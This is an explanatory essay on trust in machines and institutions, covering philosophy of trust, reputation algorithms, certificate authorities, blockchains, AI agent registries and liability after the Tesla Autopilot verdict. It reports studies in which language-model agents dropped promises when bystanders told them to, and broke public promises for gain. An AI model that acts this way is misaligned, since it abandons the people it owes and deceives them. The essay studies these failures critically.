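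Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, has a better argument for treating some machines differently from bookshelves. He complains that Lee and See's definition doesn't distinguish trust from what he calls strategic reliance, in which a person depends on something for purely practical reasons, without thinking it ought to take her dependence into account. People judge a bridge only as reliable or unreliable, but when a system such as IBM's Watson answers a question, they also judge whether it understood the question and whether the answer is relevant, much as they would with a human speaker. Nickel thinks they can reasonably do this without assuming the machine has free will or a conscience. The resulting trust is thinner than trust between people, though perhaps no thinner than trust in an institution.

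Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp base expectations of this kind on a thing's function. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they think an artificial system gets its obligations from two sorts of function, one based on its designers' intentions and the other on a history of successful performance. Goodwill can make a trustee more trustworthy, but it isn't necessary. On this view, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed to meet an obligation.

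Something can fail to do what it "ought" to do without being answerable for the failure. A train ought to be here by now, and a heart ought to pump blood, but neither owes anyone an explanation if it doesn't. These accounts show that people can hold machines to standards, but not that a machine is answerable to anyone for missing them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. People assess what the models produce, as they assess each other's statements, but according to the paper, the models undertake no commitments by producing it and so have no standing of their own.

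### A machine that promises and apologises

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, has a different answer to the claim that machines cannot respond. He concedes that they don't meet the usual criteria for trust, but thinks they can appear to people as "quasi-others", or social partners of a sort, and that people then extend a "quasi-trust" to them. In his view, how the machine appears to the trustor is what counts. Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust, which deceives people about what the machine can do and makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility. Nickel also gives little weight to appearances. Published advice to designers includes choosing the eye movements and chin shape of on-screen characters, and he thinks such features mostly show the designer's cunning.

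Coeckelbergh seems right about what people do, and Ryan seems right that a friendly appearance is no reason to trust anything. But an AI agent, meaning a system built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can write that it will do something and then not do it, which is more troublesome than looking friendly. Suppose a woman asks an agent to submit her visa application by Friday. It replies that it will, so she makes no other arrangements. It doesn't submit the form, and on Monday it writes that it is deeply sorry. If a person had done this, she would have a grievance. Whether she has one against the agent may depend on why it failed.

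A machine that breaks a promise may never have been able to keep it. Philosophers of language, following John Searle, regard a promise as defective if the speaker cannot do what was promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this to AI agents, whose abilities depend on the tools they are connected to. An agent that cannot act after a conversation ends may still promise to do something on Friday. A person who did this would be careless or dishonest, but an agent may lack accurate information about its tools.

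An AI agent may also drop a task it promised to do because somebody else in the office told it to. Among people, only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the recipient had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before they answer, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. After a release, nearly all of them resumed the promised task if a bystander told them to. The chats were artificial and only in English, but the results suggest that the models were following instructions about the promise without much regard for whom they owed it to.

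The agent may also have gained something by breaking its promise. *Empty Commitments* cites research by Shi and colleagues in which language models broke public promises for gain in strategic settings. If a person did this, it would clearly be betrayal.

Ryan wrote in 2020 that a machine's apparent emotional reactions are pre-defined and programmed. He limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. His description doesn't fit current agents well, since nobody writes their replies in advance. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, holds that when someone counts on a trustworthy person to do something, she treats that as a reason to do it. Developers could presumably train an agent to behave like this. It would keep a promise unless the recipient released it, try harder when more depended on the result, and warn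 people early if it was going to fail.

Ryan would probably still say that nothing matters to such an agent and that blaming it would be pointless. But his argument would then rest on whether responding to someone requires consciousness, which an experiment with promises could not show. Philosophers of moral agency disagree on this question. Some think a sufficiently complex functional organisation would be enough, while others insist on consciousness or real moral understanding. The dispute hardly matters for the models in the workplace test, because they fail the easier, behavioural standard too.

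*Trusting Intelligent Machines*, by Andras, Esterle and colleagues, reports that in game-theoretical models an apology preserves cooperation only if it is costly, and that for a machine the cost would have to fall on its producer. An agent can produce a thousand apologies for almost nothing. A meaningful apology to the woman with the visa application would probably include a refund, which only the company could pay. Andras and colleagues also warn that any show of guilt by a present-day machine deceives its users, although experiments with robots have found that people may respond to it.

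Engineers could instead try to make broken promises impossible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system could become more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase any private information it receives. The ability to make binding commitments is also dangerous, because a system that cannot back down is well suited to extortion. O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, considers trust redundant when the outcome is guaranteed, so people would have no need to trust a machine whose promises were perfectly secure.

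### Trust in the people behind the machine

If a refund has to come from the company, perhaps the woman trusted the company all along. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes this view, and describes talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Ryan agrees, and thinks eBay buyers rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud.

Nickel calls trust in the engineers behind a technology linear but indirect, because it passes through the technology to reach them. It is easiest to see after a disaster. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, the public lost confidence in the engineering profession. Many new engineers in Canada still receive a ring to remind them of their responsibility to society. More recently, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the collapse of a motorway bridge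 in Genoa, people directed much of their distrust at companies and government regulators. So many organisations are now behind a piece of technology that it is harder to say whom its users are trusting.

There are good reasons to doubt that trust in a machine is only trust in the people who made it. Nickel objects that people who work with an automated system depend on what it does at that moment, when no engineer is involved. He adds that engineers are also responsible for buses and bannisters, so their role cannot be what sets automation apart. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to that particular rope, and the manufacturer's good intentions are no help to her.

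Another of his objections, which is more serious for AI, is that many systems have developed beyond what their makers can understand or control. An engineer can work out what an ordinary bridge will carry, so people who trust her calculations can trust them for every crossing, but the makers of an AI agent cannot work out what it will do with each request. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan answers that companies still choose to sell such machines, and that it would be good if responsibility made them more cautious.

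The Quebec disaster suggests that Ryan has the stronger case. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had extended a type of bridge beyond its earlier range without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who could see it straining. His failure to predict the collapse didn't excuse him, because he had gone beyond what he could predict and had not kept watch. Similarly, users of an unpredictable machine can still trust its makers to have tested it, to have limited what it can reach, to watch how it behaves and to stop it if necessary, even though they can't assume that the makers know what it will do.

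Trusting the company behind an AI agent is more like trusting an agency that supplies babysitters than trusting a bridge builder. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. No agency could predict this, and parents expect only that it will choose its babysitters carefully and deal with complaints. The parents can also blame the babysitter, but if an AI agent does something equivalent, the user can blame only the company. The user's trust is therefore worth little if the company has gone out of business or has disclaimed responsibility, to whatever extent the law allows.

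### What depends on the answer

Much of an engineer's work stays the same whichever side is right. How often a car's brakes fail doesn't depend on whether we say the passenger trusts them or only relies on them. Psychologists can also keep using Lee and See's definition, because they can compare passengers' expectations with the car's record without deciding whether the car could betray anyone.

The dispute can affect whom people hold responsible. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns that the phrase may lead people to assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. For example, a company that says its AI "broke users' trust" omits its own role. *Keep Trusting* would retain the phrase but use it for the ethically important choices that people make in designing and using AI. The two positions are fairly similar in practice, since both direct attention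 to people's decisions.

The dispute also affects what designers owe to users. Nickel proposes two conditions for well-founded trust in an automated system. First, the user would accept the reasons that influence its decisions if she knew them and thought them over. Second, she has some support, such as her own experience or a colleague's, for expecting it to do the job adequately. He imagines a recruitment officer whose software filters job applications and ignores applicants' sex, age and name. The software may do this without error, but if she believes fairness requires affirmative action, it is working against her values, and she will not learn this from its record of reliable performance. Nickel concludes that engineers may have to give users information about how such a system decides, and that they should not mislead people about the grounds for trusting it.

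## Reputation scores, certificates and ledgers

One of Nickel's conditions for well-founded trust is that the user has some grounds for expecting a system to do its job. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have tried to provide such grounds by calculation, so that people and programs can deal with strangers without relying on a licensing office or a friend's advice. Some of these methods work well, but nearly all depend at some point on a party that people must trust for other reasons.

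### Trust as a number

In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed one of the first formal models of trust for computers, which he later explained for general readers in *And so, to Calculations*. An agent, which can be a person or a program, has to decide whether to cooperate with someone in a particular situation. It works out two numbers and cooperates if the first is larger than the second:

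- Situational trust = utility × importance × general trust
- Cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much it wants this to happen. General trust is an estimate based on earlier dealings with the other party. A fair-minded agent might average those dealings, while an optimist might use the best of them. An agent meeting a stranger uses its basic trust, a general disposition similar to what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust.

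Suppose two parents are considering a babysitter. They put utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5 and general trust at 0.9, which gives a situational trust of 0.36. They put the risk at 0.3 and the babysitter's competence at 0.75, which gives a threshold of 0.2. Their trust exceeds the threshold, so they hire her. If the evening were twice as important, the two numbers would be 0.72 and 0.4, and they would still hire her. Importance multiplies both numbers, so it can never change the decision. Marsh's own example of importance is a soldier who leaves tomorrow on a six-month mission and wants a few hours alone with a partner. The soldier might well accept a babysitter whom a couple who go to the cinema weekly would turn down, but if their other values are the same, the formulas give both couples the same answer.

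Marsh encourages readers to adapt the model, so this flaw is easy to repair. A harder problem is that the agent has to guess most of the inputs.

### Counting good and bad deals

Reputation systems replace some of the guesswork with records. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate a trader's score from the number of good outcomes, r, and the number of bad ones, s:

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

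The score estimates the chance that the next deal will go well. Before seeing any evidence, the method treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Updating on the evidence gives a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. Adding 1 to the number of good deals and 2 to the total keeps the score near 0.5 when there is little evidence. A trader with one good deal and no bad ones gets 2/3, or 0.67, while one with 98 good deals and 2 bad ones gets 99/102, or 0.97.

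A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5. A cheat with more bad deals than good ones scores lower, so he gains by opening a new account. A trader with a long good record can cheat for some time before a new account would raise his score. The trader with 98 good deals could cheat 97 times in a row before his score fell below 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of all earlier feedback each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good deals counts as only ten, and seven bad deals in a row then bring the score below 0.5. But a perfectly honest trader can never score more than about 0.92.

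Traders can also inflate the number of good outcomes. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. One possible defence is to give more weight to feedback on expensive deals, so that a trader cannot use a reputation built on trinkets to sell a painting. But the men could have got around this by reporting expensive sales to each other.

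### Rating the raters

Another defence is to give more weight to ratings from people who have good ratings themselves. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applied this to file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers' computers and often got fakes or viruses. Each computer divides one unit of trust among the others according to how satisfactory its downloads from them have been. The algorithm then calculates each computer's score by adding up the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the computers that give it, and repeats this until the scores settle.

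This is not enough to stop a group of cheats who trust only each other. Suppose the honest computers mistakenly give 1% of their trust to such a group. The group gives none back, so its share of the network's standing grows each time the algorithm repeats the calculation, until the group has all of it. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by making every computer give a fixed share of its trust to a few computers chosen in advance. If that share is 10%, the group ends up with about 8% of the standing. In their simulations, the method still greatly reduced the number of bad downloads when 70% of the computers belonged to a malicious group.

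Kamvar and colleagues wanted the network to police itself without a central authority. Yet they call the pre-trusted computers "essential" and suggest they might belong to the network's designers. So someone has to decide whom to trust before the calculation can start, and a mistake then would compromise all the scores.

### Cheap names

A cheat without accomplices can invent them by posing as several participants. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions. The only direct way to check that two strangers on a network are different people is to set them a task that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Even then, a cheat with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as ten people. If the tests take place at different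 times, he can pass as any number, because he can use the same machine for each. Asking participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because once the cheat has enough accepted identities to vouch for one more, he can vouch for as many as he likes.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could stop Sybil attacks completely, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring that the authority issues only one identity to each participant. Past behaviour is not a reliable guide because, as Yu (2008) points out in *SybilGuard*, false identities can behave well at first, for example by storing another user's backup files, and later do far more damage by throwing the files away.

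If a community cannot stop people from changing their names, it can penalise them for doing so. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large group of players who meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can safely cooperate, because a known cheat will be cheated in the next round. When players can change names freely, a player can cheat in every round and return each time as a newcomer.

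The group can prevent players from cheating and returning under new names by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means putting up with being cheated by established players. Someone who cheats gains 1, but if he comes back under a new name, he loses 1 in a round where an established player would have earned at least 1. Established players cheat honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. An entry fee would make it safe to trust newcomers immediately, but it would also keep some people out.

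The disadvantage of being a new seller on eBay seems to have been fairly small, at least for postcards. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an established dealer who had a net score of more than 2,000. He listed 200 matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. Across the 198 pairs analysed, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 20%. He sold 63% of the lots listed under that name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. No bidder showed any sign of noticing that all eight sellers were the same man.

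Buyers gave too little weight to complaints. Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two negative comments about each, but in 35 further pairs this made no difference to what buyers would pay. Yet such comments are informative. In earlier eBay data on sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings, those with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales, while those who already had one such rating got another on 2.5%. The buyers may not have looked at the comments, since eBay showed only the net score on the sale page.

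The record was also incomplete. Only about half of buyers left feedback, and sellers received negative feedback 1% of the time. Friedman and Resnick mention that users apparently held back complaints for fear of receiving them in return. The beta formula would give sellers in such a market excellent scores, because it counts only the bad outcomes that people report.

### Certificates

Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate provider that gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, with encryption to hide the person's real name. This would keep people anonymous while preventing them from starting over under a new name, but everyone would have to trust the provider to issue only one pseudonym per person in each community.

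Websites already depend on guarantors of a similar kind. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address. The site's owner creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The authority checks that the owner controls the address, then signs a certificate linking the address to the public key. When someone visits the site, her browser checks that the signature traces back to an authority approved by the maker of the browser or operating system, and that the site holds the secret key. Most visitors never learn the authority's name. The checks confirm that they have reached the right address, but a fraudulent shop can also have a valid certificate.

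In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. It became public at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of Google's genuine keys. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and by late September the company was bankrupt.

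DigiNotar stood to lose its whole business if its security failed, but this did not make it careful enough. The risk may even have encouraged the company to keep quiet about the break-in, because admitting it was likely to ruin the company. Google's users suffered even though Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. Any authority on the list could vouch for any address, so one careless authority could endanger the users of any site. Removing DigiNotar from the list was awkward because the Dutch government used its certificates for government websites. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request.

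Browser makers now require certificate authorities to record their certificates in public logs, where the owner of a web address can look for false ones. If somebody checks these logs, they are a fairly good answer to Shapiro's question of who guards the guardians.

### Ledgers

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wanted to do without guarantors. *Trustworthy humans and machines*, by Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, quotes Nakamoto's aim in 2008 of making electronic payments "without relying on trust". Normally a bank keeps the record of payments and makes sure nobody spends the same money twice. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers each keep a copy of the record, known as a blockchain. Some of them compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of payments. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so to change an old payment, a cheat would have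 to solve the puzzles for all the later blocks again, faster than everyone else was adding new ones.

Douceur had described a similar puzzle as a test of identity. Bitcoin avoids that problem by basing influence on computing power instead of identities, so a cheat gains nothing by pretending to be a thousand people. But a group with most of the computing power could rewrite recent payments, and users have to trust that no such group will form.

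A Bitcoin payment is an entry in the record, so it needs little more than a reliable record. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also runs smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million into one of them, an investment fund called the DAO. It had no directors, and investors were supposed to vote on how to spend the money. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

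On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a mistake in the fund's code. The program paid out money before it updated the balance, so an investor could trigger a second withdrawal before the program recorded the first. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. Under the fund's own terms, this was arguably not theft.

The program's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, and people used the time to argue about what to do. In July most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the ether to where the investors could reclaim it. A minority thought that nobody should be able to reverse a transaction and kept using the old ledger, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. This left two ledgers with the same history up to July, and people had to choose which one to treat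 as Ethereum.

Degli-Esposti and Arroyo compare the difference between dependability and trustworthiness to the difference between applying a policy and writing one. Ethereum was dependable in June 2016, because it ran the DAO's program exactly as written. But the program was badly written, and few investors could have checked it. Merchant, Jha and Singh (2016), in *The Use of Trust in Social Machines*, observe that trust in open-source software passes to the community that develops it. The DAO's investors got their money back because most of Ethereum's community was willing to override the code.

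### Registries for AI agents

Developers are now trying to use these methods for AI agents that hire and pay each other. Suppose a travel company's agent needs to find another agent to translate documents. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, agents advertise their skills on "agent cards", but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that these contain only the agents' own claims.

According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), the Ethereum standard ERC-8004 adds three registries. The first gives each agent a lasting identity through a token linked to its card, and the second stores feedback from clients. The third stores further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof or a hardware check, about how the agent behaves or what it is running on.

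People have registered many agents, but the records so far are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. The updated figures in *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) put the totals at 530,266 registrations and 505,567 items of feedback by 1 September 2026. The survey argues that if a few dozen addresses control a registry's feedback, the registry offers no more assurance than an empty one. The travel company's agent would not detect this if it checked only whether a translator had any feedback. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research by Xiong and colleagues that found many of the registered agents are placeholders. Most of this was predictable from Douceur's work, since it costs little to register an agent or leave feedback.

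*Tempting the Agent* distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity on the blockchain. An operator whose agent gets a bad reputation can register another one, even if the first agent's token is permanent.

Other proposals bring back a guarantor. *AgentHub* (2025), modelled on existing registries of software packages, would authenticate the publishers of agents, require signed descriptions, keep public logs and allow an agent's entry to be revoked. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs and what each relies on. One uses accounts on the software platform GitHub and control of a web address. Another uses secure web connections, so it depends on the same certificate authorities as any website. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that many ways of making reputation systems practical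 amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the claim that the systems are "trustless".

Even an honest record may describe a system that no longer exists. Suppose a translation agent has 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones when its operator replaces the underlying model. Its score is still 0.97, but that score is based on the old model's work. Resetting the score to 0.5 would discard evidence about the operator, whose testing and customer service may be as good as before. A forgetting factor is an imperfect compromise because it discounts old evidence gradually, while the model changes all at once.

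A better solution would be to keep separate records for the operator and for each version of the model. Registries could do this if they followed *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, which recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. When an operator switched to a new version, the operator's record would carry over. The old version's record would be weaker evidence, since the new one may fail on tasks that the old one handled well. Safety statistics for driverless cars have the same problem.

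Separate records would help new agents too. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a new agent's model may already have a long history in other agents. A failure by any of them is some evidence against the rest, though agents with the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions and tools.

### Where the judgment goes

Of the six things institutions do for strangers, computers are best at keeping a shared record and checking identities. A bidder on eBay could see a seller's score immediately, while a merchant in Fustat waited for a ship to bring news of his agent in Palermo. Computers can also confirm that two messages were signed with the same key, but not how many keys one person has.

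A blockchain can also hold a stake, but it can't determine on its own when someone should lose it. The travel company could put the translator's fee and a deposit into a smart contract that pays out when the work is satisfactory. Somebody outside the blockchain has to assess the translation and report the result to the contract. ERC-8004 allows for validators to do this, and they may have a stake of their own. That stake gives them a reason to be honest, but somebody then has to judge the validators.

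When something goes wrong, the people who control the software now mostly decide what to do about it. Browser makers decided what should happen to DigiNotar, and the people who ran Ethereum's computers decided what should happen to the DAO's money. Both decisions were probably reasonable. But investors in the DAO could not have known in advance who would decide their case or by what rules, whereas merchants at the Champagne fairs knew which officials would hear their complaints.

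## Sanctions and responsibility when a machine fails

A taxi driver who crashes through carelessness may be hurt, and he may lose his licence, his savings or his freedom. These risks are part of why a stranger can safely get into his car. The software in a driverless taxi has nothing comparable to lose, so a licence would not give it the same reason to be careful. This is the main argument that institutional trust does not transfer from people to machines.

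### The responsibility gap

Institutions keep people reliable partly by penalizing them when they fail, but a machine earns nothing for itself, so it has nothing to forfeit. Any penalty for its failures must therefore fall on a person or a company. But people normally blame someone only for what that person could have foreseen or controlled, and a system that learns from data may do things that its makers did not foresee and its owner could not have stopped. In that case nobody seems to deserve the blame, and perhaps nobody has enough reason to prevent the next failure.

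Normally a manufacturer is responsible for how it builds a machine and an operator for how she uses it, because each controls that part. But if a machine keeps learning after delivery, neither controls what it learns. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias therefore concluded that a society that uses such machines must accept that it cannot justly hold anybody responsible for some of the harm they cause.

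The argument probably exaggerates how much a machine needs a stake. A stake gives drivers a reason to stay sober and awake, which software doesn't need. People rely on brakes, which have no stake, because engineers test them. Stakes matter more when nobody can test every situation in advance, as is often the case for a car that has to find its own way around a delivery van. Even then, it may be enough for the company to have a stake, since it decides how much to spend on testing.

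Training can also give an AI model something like a stake. Developers often reward some outputs and penalise others, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely. This is closer to repairing a machine than to fining a person, and it steers the model towards what the developers measure, which may not be quite what they want.

### Paying without being to blame

Courts often make people pay for harm that they neither chose nor foresaw. An employer has to compensate a cyclist whom its delivery driver carelessly knocks down, even if it chose and trained the driver well. In England the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody can show that it was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should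 pay for the harm it does, and is often in the best position to reduce the risk. If that is right, victims can be compensated when a machine fails and nobody is to blame, and companies still have a reason to be careful.

These precedents fit machines imperfectly. An employer is usually liable only if its employee did something wrong, which a court decides by asking what a reasonable person would have done. The right test is not obvious for a machine that drives better than people in most conditions but worse in a few.

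Product liability requires a defect. Florida's courts use two tests for one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in an appeal. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Florida law also judges a product by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the company made it. Whether a product is defective can therefore depend on what the company could have foreseen, a question that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Making companies liable for driverless cars as owners are for tigers, with no need to prove a defect, would avoid this, but companies would then have to pay even for crashes that no car or driver could have prevented.

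An insurer that charges more for models with worse safety records gives manufacturers a reason to improve their cars, even if nobody can explain a particular crash. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, so victims do not have to prove what went wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

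Shared software makes this risk hard to insure. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1% chance of a serious crash this year. If the crashes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, and money for 130 claims will almost always be enough. Suppose instead that all the cars run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that an update makes every one of them crash. The expected number is still 100, but the insurer will face either no claims or 10,000. Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, and insurers may not be able to tell where from past records.

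New Zealand compensates people injured in accidents through a public scheme, whoever was at fault, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue. An article in The Conversation suggests that a similar scheme might suit autonomous systems. People could then trust a machine that sometimes fails, and they would not have to fight a multinational company in court. The article describes its claims about what people need before they trust such systems as "educated guesses". A public fund would give people good recourse, but it would be a weak sanction on companies unless it charged them according to the harm their machines did.

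None of these arrangements identifies a culprit. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argued that people often want someone punished as well as compensation paid, and that they may pick a scapegoat when no suitable culprit exists. The most likely scapegoat is the person assigned to supervise the machine. McGarry's *Trust Me?* (2021) describes a workshop with 22 experts, one of whom mentioned research in which people put more of the blame on the human when a supervised system made a mistake. McGarry told the group that an operator could end up in court over a part of the system she had not known was her responsibility.

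*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests, as a question for research, that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. If so, an employee could be blamed for following a machine that her employer had told her to follow.

### The Autopilot verdict

An American jury had to divide responsibility for a death between a driver and a car manufacturer. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing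 beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The trial was about strict liability. According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the judge let the jury consider whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to give adequate warnings, but not whether it had built the car badly or negligently misrepresented it. The plaintiffs said the car should also have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane.

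In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share of that was $42.6 million. Of this share, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone has to pay. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he will not pay his share of the award (The Express Tribune, 2025).

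Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

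The verdict is weak evidence on whether liability can close Matthias's gap, because nobody claimed that Autopilot had learned to do something unforeseeable. The jury judged decisions people at Tesla had made about where drivers could use Autopilot and how the car would monitor them, and it readily found two parties responsible.

The Chamber's brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the car's assistance features by pressing the accelerator. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane would have made cars stop for nonexistent threats and risk being hit from behind. It also warns that if a company has to pay because it added one safety feature but not three more, it may add none. This last point has some force, but a feature that encourages drivers to look away also creates a danger that a car without it lacks. An association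 of insurers with nearly 63% of the American property and casualty market joined the brief, which also objects that such verdicts are unpredictable. Unpredictability is a particular problem for insurers because they have to set premiums in advance.

The result depended heavily on who was killed. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most American states, a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing. Tesla could therefore owe $243 million when its design contributes to a bystander's death, but nothing when the same design contributes equally to a driver's.

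Economists justify punitive damages by just this kind of escape. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if a company pays for only some of the harm it causes, courts should raise the payment to make up for the rest. Suppose H is the harm for which the company is responsible and q is the chance that it has to pay. It faces the full cost on average if

payment = H/q

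In the Florida case H, Tesla's share of the compensation, was $42.6 million and the total payment was $242.6 million, or 5.7 times as much. That would be the right amount if Tesla paid for about 18% of the harm it was responsible for in such crashes. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times H. With that limit, the total would be four times H, which would be right if Tesla paid for a quarter of the harm. The jury did not calculate its award this way, and outsiders cannot work out the true percentage because many of the settlements are secret.

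Legislators can also reduce how much a company stands to lose when its system fails. In 2026, Florida's Senate considered a bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Who can audit the machine

Knowles and Richards think that members of the public neither can nor should judge AI systems one by one. Most people do not choose the AI that a lender or an employer uses on them, and often they do not know about it. But they can reasonably trust or distrust the whole arrangement of laws, auditors and regulators around AI, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution".

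Knowles and Richards propose that developers document how they built and tested each system and what it is for. Auditors with enough expertise and legal power would examine these documents and stop the use of harmful systems. Their decisions would form something like case law, helping later auditors judge similar systems consistently. The public would have to see that auditors removed bad systems, but would not need to understand the documents. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a system's workings to the public could reduce trust, by implying that people have to check it themselves.

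Knowles and Richards base their argument on sociological theory and do not measure whether visible sanctions make people trust AI more. Their argument also depends on auditors obtaining the facts. They acknowledge that existing laws on safety and discrimination are hard to enforce against AI, because its workings are opaque and people may not notice that it has harmed them.

The Florida case shows how hard it can be to get the facts even after an obvious harm. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data, which engineers can turn into a video of what the car's systems detected. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023, but Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete package. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered all the data and found that the car had sent it to Tesla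 after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) states that Tesla had possessed the data all along.

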